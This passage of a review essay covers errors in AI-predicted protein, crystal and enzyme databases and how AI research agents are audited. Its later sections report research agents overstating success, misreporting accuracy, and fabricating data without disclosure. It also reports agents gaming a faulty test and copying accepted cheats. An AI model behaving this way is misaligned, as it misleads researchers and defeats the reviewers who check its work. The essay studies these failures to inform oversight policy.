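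Even the three laboratory tests were less conclusive than they looked, because a protein can show a predicted activity as a weak side reaction that isn't its main function. The prediction for YgfF held up. YjdM catalysed the predicted reaction in a test tube, but in other bacteria its gene is rarely near genes for related reactions, so its role in the cell remains uncertain. YciO made the expected product about 20,000 times more slowly than TsaC, the enzyme known to make it, and experiments in living cells showed that YciO cannot replace TsaC.

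The 54% comes from proteins that decades of research had left without a full label. They were probably harder than average, so the figure is not the model's error rate for enzymes in general. But *E. coli* is among the best-studied organisms. For an obscure soil bacterium, researchers would have fewer mutants and known pathways to check the same predictions against, and more wrong labels would probably go undetected.

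### Five safeguards compared

The three fields differ in the safeguards available to them:

| Safeguard | Protein structures | Crystals | Enzyme functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of measured truth | PDB, over 250,000 structures | ICSD, about 200,000 entries | Experimental data for 15% of UniProt proteins at most |
| Blind tests | CASP and CAMEO | Matches between GNoME and later experiments | Three proteins tested after prediction |
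| Calibrated score for each entry | pLDDT and PAE, reliable on average | Decomposition energy, not a probability of synthesis | Probability for each label, with doubtful calibration |
| Cheap plausibility checks | Bond geometry, agreement between near-identical proteins | Symmetry statistics, rules about similar elements | Known pathways, enzymes that already do the job |
| Maintainer who issues corrections | The AFDB's managers | Database hosts, and a journal for the A-Lab | Curators of databases such as UniProt |

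The strongest evidence concerns plausibility checks. In both disputes, critics found many doubtful entries without new experiments, using knowledge that predated the predictions and much of which the developers could have applied themselves. Cheetham and Seshadri suggest building in the fact that the rare-earth elements behave very much alike, as do zirconium and hafnium. A program could likewise reject an enzyme label if the organism lacks the rest of the pathway. Some checks are practical only for small collections. Specialists reviewed 453 proteins by hand, but nobody could do the same for 381,000 crystals. AlphaFold's structures usually pass the standard geometry checks even when they are wrong, so easy checks help more in materials science and enzyme research, which made less use of them.

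The cases also show that measured data matter, but a large archive is not enough. Reviewers could refute 119 of the enzyme predictions because someone had already studied the protein or its metabolic pathway, but 42 remained undecided for lack of such evidence. Materials scientists had records of disorder in the ICSD, but the calculations behind GNoME could not represent it. Failed syntheses are also rarely published, so the ICSD has few examples of compounds that chemists could not make.

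Better scores could plausibly have prevented these errors, but this is unproven. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between decomposition energy and success among the A-Lab's targets, so a user could not have relied on that number to choose which compounds to make. A score calibrated against DFT would also have missed disorder. The evidence is more hopeful for enzymes, where de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues found that correct labels usually depended strongly on a few residues, while wrong ones depended on none in particular. That difference might help flag wrong labels, if it holds for proteins outside the set they studied.

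The case for blind tests is also indirect. Comparing GNoME's predictions with later experiments was a partial substitute for a blind test, but counting only matches could not reveal the artificial order in the predicted structures. A contest to predict the measured structure, including any disorder, probably would have revealed it. For enzymes, testing on labels withheld from training would have kept the model from getting credit for labels it had already seen. Neither dispute includes a comparison between models that were blind-tested and models that were not, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

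Corrected AFDB files appeared 96 days after the faulty release in 2022, while the A-Lab correction took more than two years. This difference does not prove that a dedicated maintainer speeds up corrections, because the AFDB's managers were fixing an undisputed software fault, whereas the A-Lab group and its critics disagreed about what counted as a new material. After the correction, the one-line summary above the A-Lab paper still described 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

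Crystal databases especially need maintenance because each new compound can change the stability of others. GNoME's discoveries pushed at least 5,000 supposedly stable materials off the convex hull, and future discoveries will push off some of GNoME's materials too. Any copy of the list that nobody recalculates will still list them as stable.

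## What the experience implies for overseeing AI in science

Silent errors are not limited to databases. AI agents now run experiments on computers and write papers about them, and a wrong result in such a paper can look as good as a right one. The experience with AlphaFold, GNoME and the enzyme labels supports an argument about how to oversee this work:

1. AI systems produce too many results for anyone to check each one.
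2. A model's own confidence can miss errors shared by a whole class of results.
3. People find such errors through independent evidence, often because an attentive user notices something odd.
4. Independent evidence and the capacity for repair do not grow automatically with output.

If these premises hold, funders and institutions should pay for measurement, provenance and correction, and keep paying for them when budgets tighten. But each premise faces a serious objection.

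### Can anyone check everything?

Experimenters deposited 5,306 structures in the PDB in the first quarter of 2026, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026). At that rate, they would need more than 11,000 years to determine as many structures as there are in version 6 of the AFDB.

Mathematics is a counterexample, because a small program can check every line of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. Programmers can also prove that software meets its specification. Mo gives the example of knot theory, where DeepMind's neural networks found patterns that suggested new conjectures. Mathematicians then proved the conjectures, so nobody had to trust the networks.

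This exception covers some of the software that science depends on. A compiler proven correct might have prevented the AFDB's 2022 fault. But a proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and learning how a real enzyme folds takes a measurement. The premise therefore holds for claims about the physical world but not for formal claims.

### Will better models fix the confidence scores?

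Later models have corrected some overconfident predictions. AlphaFold 3, for example, gives most of the implausible β-solenoids much lower confidence scores than AlphaFold 2 did. CASP's organisers wrote in 2026 that the accuracy estimates model builders supply are "consistently reliable".

For single proteins that is fair on average, but errors in a rare class of protein barely change the average. New models can also bring new errors, as AlphaFold 3 did with false structure in disordered regions. CASP first asked builders to estimate their own accuracy for nucleic acids and protein–ligand complexes in 2026, so there is little track record for those estimates. A better model also does not correct an existing database. The AFDB still holds AlphaFold 2's predictions, including any to which AlphaFold 3 would give low confidence.

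A research agent's own report that a task succeeded is a cruder equivalent of a confidence score. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks, none of which passed verification. The gap between reported and verified success closed only when the system required verification before accepting a claim.

### Could developers find the errors before release?

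Developers could often have caught these errors before release. Comparing near-identical proteins would probably have exposed the 2022 fault before any user saw it, and critics of GNoME and the enzyme labels relied mostly on knowledge that was already published. Such checks take little effort, so developers have little excuse for skipping them.

Still, a test before release finds only the errors that someone thought to look for. The people who caught the enzyme errors knew which compounds *E. coli* makes, and a team of machine-learning specialists may not. For protein structures, the PDB supplies most of the data for both training and testing, so tests can miss errors that come from gaps in the archive. Testing before release reduces the errors that reach users but does not replace outside scrutiny.

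A recent case shows how saved records make early detection possible. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, result and version of its code. During development, the system gained access to test data it should not have seen, and AI audit agents discovered this in the saved records. The team then found the round of work responsible, restored an earlier version, blocked access to the test data and reran the affected research.

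### What logs and code reveal about AI research agents

An AI agent's logs, code and result files are the nearest thing its paper has to raw measurements. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that take a project from idea to finished paper. In some runs they flipped 20% of the test labels at random, so a sound method could score only about 80% accuracy. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% accuracy in two runs. It had used only part of the data provided or had generated its own, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this.

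Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to recognise four kinds of flaw, such as training on test data or reporting only the best of many results. Half the projects contained the flaw in question. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

The auditor's 74% accuracy is too low for rejecting papers automatically. It caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if 10% of submitted papers had a given flaw, only about 22% of the papers flagged for it would actually have it. The auditor ran on a 2025 model, and newer models may do better.

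Many of the errors in agents' papers are hard to see because the numbers are real. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the benchmark's integrity check. The team traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run.

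Suppose a paper reports 91% accuracy for a new method, but the 91% belongs to an older method in the same folder. A program that only searches the files for "91" would approve the claim. In the team's data, such searches accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. The team's checker also tests whether the surrounding words identify the right result. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%), but it could certify only about a quarter of all claims. Most of the rest were traceable too, so failing this check is not evidence of an error.

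Agents can also reach correct answers through bad reasoning, which checking the answers alone would not reveal. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 runs on tasks such as identifying a molecule from its spectra. In 68% of the reasoning records, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it. In only 26% did the agent revise a belief because evidence contradicted it. The other 74% are not necessarily all failures, since some runs may have produced no contradictory evidence.

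The three models in that study (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS) are much less capable than those available at the end of 2026. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered far more than the software around it, so current models may reason differently.

Pressure to finish a task can lead AI models to invent data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark that gave seven models tasks they could complete honestly only by admitting failure. When the necessary data were missing, all seven made up substitutes, and only some disclosed it. Removing the pressure to complete the task made undisclosed fabrication much rarer, but the models still fabricated data. A reader of the resulting paper would need the logs to detect an undisclosed substitution.

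### Can checking keep pace with output?

Automated laboratories are making some measurements much cheaper. Anthropic and Adaptyv's *Protein Design Competition* offers more than $1 million of laboratory work to test over 5,000 AI-designed proteins, or roughly $200 each. The results will be public. A Chinese contest that opened in September 2026 will also test at least 5,000 designs (江, 2026, *“长江杯”全球AI蛋白质设计挑战赛启动*). The number of structural measurements is growing quickly too. The public archive of cryo-EM maps took 17 years to reach 10,000 entries in 2019 and passed 50,000 in 2025, according to wwPDB's *2026 News*.

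This growth weakens the fourth premise but does not refute it. The contests mainly test whether a protein can be made and functions, which costs much less than determining its structure. They also test selected designs, so their results will not give an error rate for any database. The growth also depends on sponsors and staff. wwPDB describes the volume of new cryo-EM data as a continuing challenge for processing, curation and peer review.

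AI reviewers could expand checking faster than laboratories can. In tests by Queen and colleagues, scientists working with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists reviewing by hand. In a separate test with planted errors, an audit agent working alone scored 96.5% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. *RIDAR* (2026) describes a system that can audit an agent while it works by comparing its plans, experiments and claims with a ledger of the task's goals, limits and recorded results.

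These results are strong, but Queen and colleagues were testing their own system, and planted errors include only the kinds someone anticipated. AI judges can also disagree about how good a paper must be to pass. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge grade 30 of the benchmark's submissions, it ranked the agents' makers in the same order as the official judge but passed twice as many papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites audits in which AI reviewers rated AI-written papers too highly.

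Faults may spread even when a reviewer catches nearly all of them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and agents could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

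In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The record marked nearly all of these cheats as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) still went on to cheat. Late correction also had a limited effect, with a note saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reducing copying from 96% to 68%.

Explicit warnings worked better. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and two did after two warnings. A warning had much less effect once the cheat was accepted into the record, and 82% still copied it. Behavior also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

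Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the percentages may not apply to scientific work. The study measured how workers responded to review, not whether reviewers become more lenient. Still, it gives teams that use AI reviewers good reason to remove rejected work from the shared record or attach a clear explanation of what is wrong with it.

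AI auditing has a further limit that better models will not remove. An audit of logs tests whether a paper matches the work behind it. If an agent correctly reports what it found in a wrong AFDB entry, its logs, code and paper will all agree, and an auditor that looks up the protein in the AFDB will take the same error as confirmation. Only evidence from outside the database can expose the mistake, and collecting it costs money. This is the main reason to fund measurements alongside AI research instead of expecting AI reviewers to replace them.

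### Comparing the practical options

Database managers, journals and funders have several ways to act on this argument. They differ in price and in the errors they would catch.

| Option | Main cost | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit only high-confidence entries | Lost coverage | Errors that lower the score, such as the 2022 fault | Silent errors |
| Publish everything with labels | Users' attention | Misuse of entries with known weaknesses | Silent errors |
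| Require random audits | Laboratory work | Common silent errors, with an estimate of their rate | Rare classes, unless sampled separately |
| Require logs and code | Storage, privacy, reviewers' time | Misattributed numbers, selective reporting, undisclosed changes to data | Errors in the data the agent relied on |
| Name a maintainer who must issue corrections | Permanent staff | Nothing directly, but reported errors get fixed | Errors that nobody reports |

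Strict admission rules take little effort to apply and remove many bad entries, but the rest still need checking. In the electro-optic database of Manoj and colleagues, an automatic gate rejected 402 of 816 candidate values, but 30 of the 112 accepted values that the group checked were defective. Simple checks, mostly rules about which values a crystal's symmetry permits, caught 21 of the 30 without reference data. Strict rules also discard good entries. The AFDB's filters for complexes probably removed most real homodimers.

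Labels keep those entries available and take little effort to add, but they help only if they stay with the data. *ModelCIF Update* (Tauriello, Lill and Sgrignani, 2026) describes a file format for storing predicted structures that is meant to make them reproducible. In October 2025, according to EMBL, the AFDB also began offering downloads of the sequence alignments AlphaFold used for its predictions. Users who already suspect an error in a structure can now examine these alignments, which may help explain it.

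Random audits are the only option in the table that can estimate how many silent errors a database contains. Determining hundreds of structures would be expensive, but a simpler test can answer some questions. For example, nobody knows what share of the AFDB's 1.75 million predicted homodimers are real. If a laboratory could test whether a protein pairs with itself for about $200, the contest's price, checking 400 random entries would cost $80,000, or about an eighth of NIH's 2023 grant to CASP. The audit would estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points. The real price would probably be higher, and some proteins would drop out because the laboratory could not produce them.

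An average error rate can understate the harm when users search for extremes. In a test dataset with known errors, Manoj and colleagues found that 89% of the 20 largest values were wrong. Someone looking for the best material would have picked mostly from incorrect entries. Auditors should therefore draw an extra sample from the top-ranked entries.

Logs are most useful for research agents, which often make mistakes in the steps between data and paper. Mo acknowledges that logs take up storage and can expose sensitive data. People also can't read every log, so Mo proposes automatic checks for everything, human review of flagged items and a random sample, and full review only for high-stakes claims. The low precision of Luo and colleagues' auditor is a good reason to include the random sample, because it would also reveal what the automatic checks miss.

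The other measures are worthwhile only if there is a maintainer, since finding an error does little good if nobody corrects it. Corrections also have to reach copies of the data. RCSB.org, which hosts copies of AFDB models, finished moving them to version 6 in May 2026, more than seven months after the public release, according to RCSB PDB's *Computed Structure Models (CSMs) at RCSB.org Updated from AlphaFold, ModelArchive*.

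An institution should be responsible for correcting errors, because project teams break up. In August 2026, Scientific American reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the group that built AlphaFold (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*). The database and prediction server remained available, and EMBL-EBI and Google DeepMind had renewed their partnership the previous October. John Moult, a founder of CASP, doubted that the breakup would do serious harm, because other groups now carry on the work. His reassurance applies to new models, but outside groups cannot issue corrections to the AFDB itself.

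For a database like the AFDB, labels and a permanent maintainer are the best place to start. They cost little compared with laboratory work, and without them an audit's findings would be hard to trace and slow to reach users. The next priority is small audits of the kinds of entries most likely to be wrong.

### What the rules require in 2026

Current rules focus on disclosure and human responsibility. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) tell researchers to report substantial use of AI and to remain responsible for everything they publish. They also advise sharing prompts and outputs "if relevant". These non-binding guidelines are for researchers, including applicants for European Union research funding, as well as universities and funders.

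Journals have firmer rules on the same points. *Journal AI Policies in 2026*, a count by Manusights, a commercial service for authors, covered 49 policies in October 2026. Of these, 44 required authors to disclose AI use, and none allowed an AI system to be an author. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* also cover AI agents and make authors responsible for verifying the tools' output. Elsevier forbids using AI to create or alter images that represent primary experimental data, according to its *Updated generative AI policies for journals*.

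These rules assign responsibility for errors but do little to help anyone find them. A referee who knows that an agent wrote the analysis still cannot see which run produced a given number. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with every paper by an AI research system, but Mo found no major journal that requires agents' logs.

Databases have different rules for accepting computed structures. The PDB still refuses purely computed models, which protects the archive's independence but leaves others to judge the quality of predictions. The AFDB accepts large outside collections if they use AlphaFold 2 and have a strong scientific justification, but its published conditions do not mention an independent test of accuracy. EMBL-EBI credits the providers on each entry's page and in the file, so users can trace a structure to its source.

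The PDB also offers a precedent for requiring logs, because it makes experimenters deposit the measurements behind their structures. Journals could similarly require logs for papers by AI agents, and funders could pay to store them.
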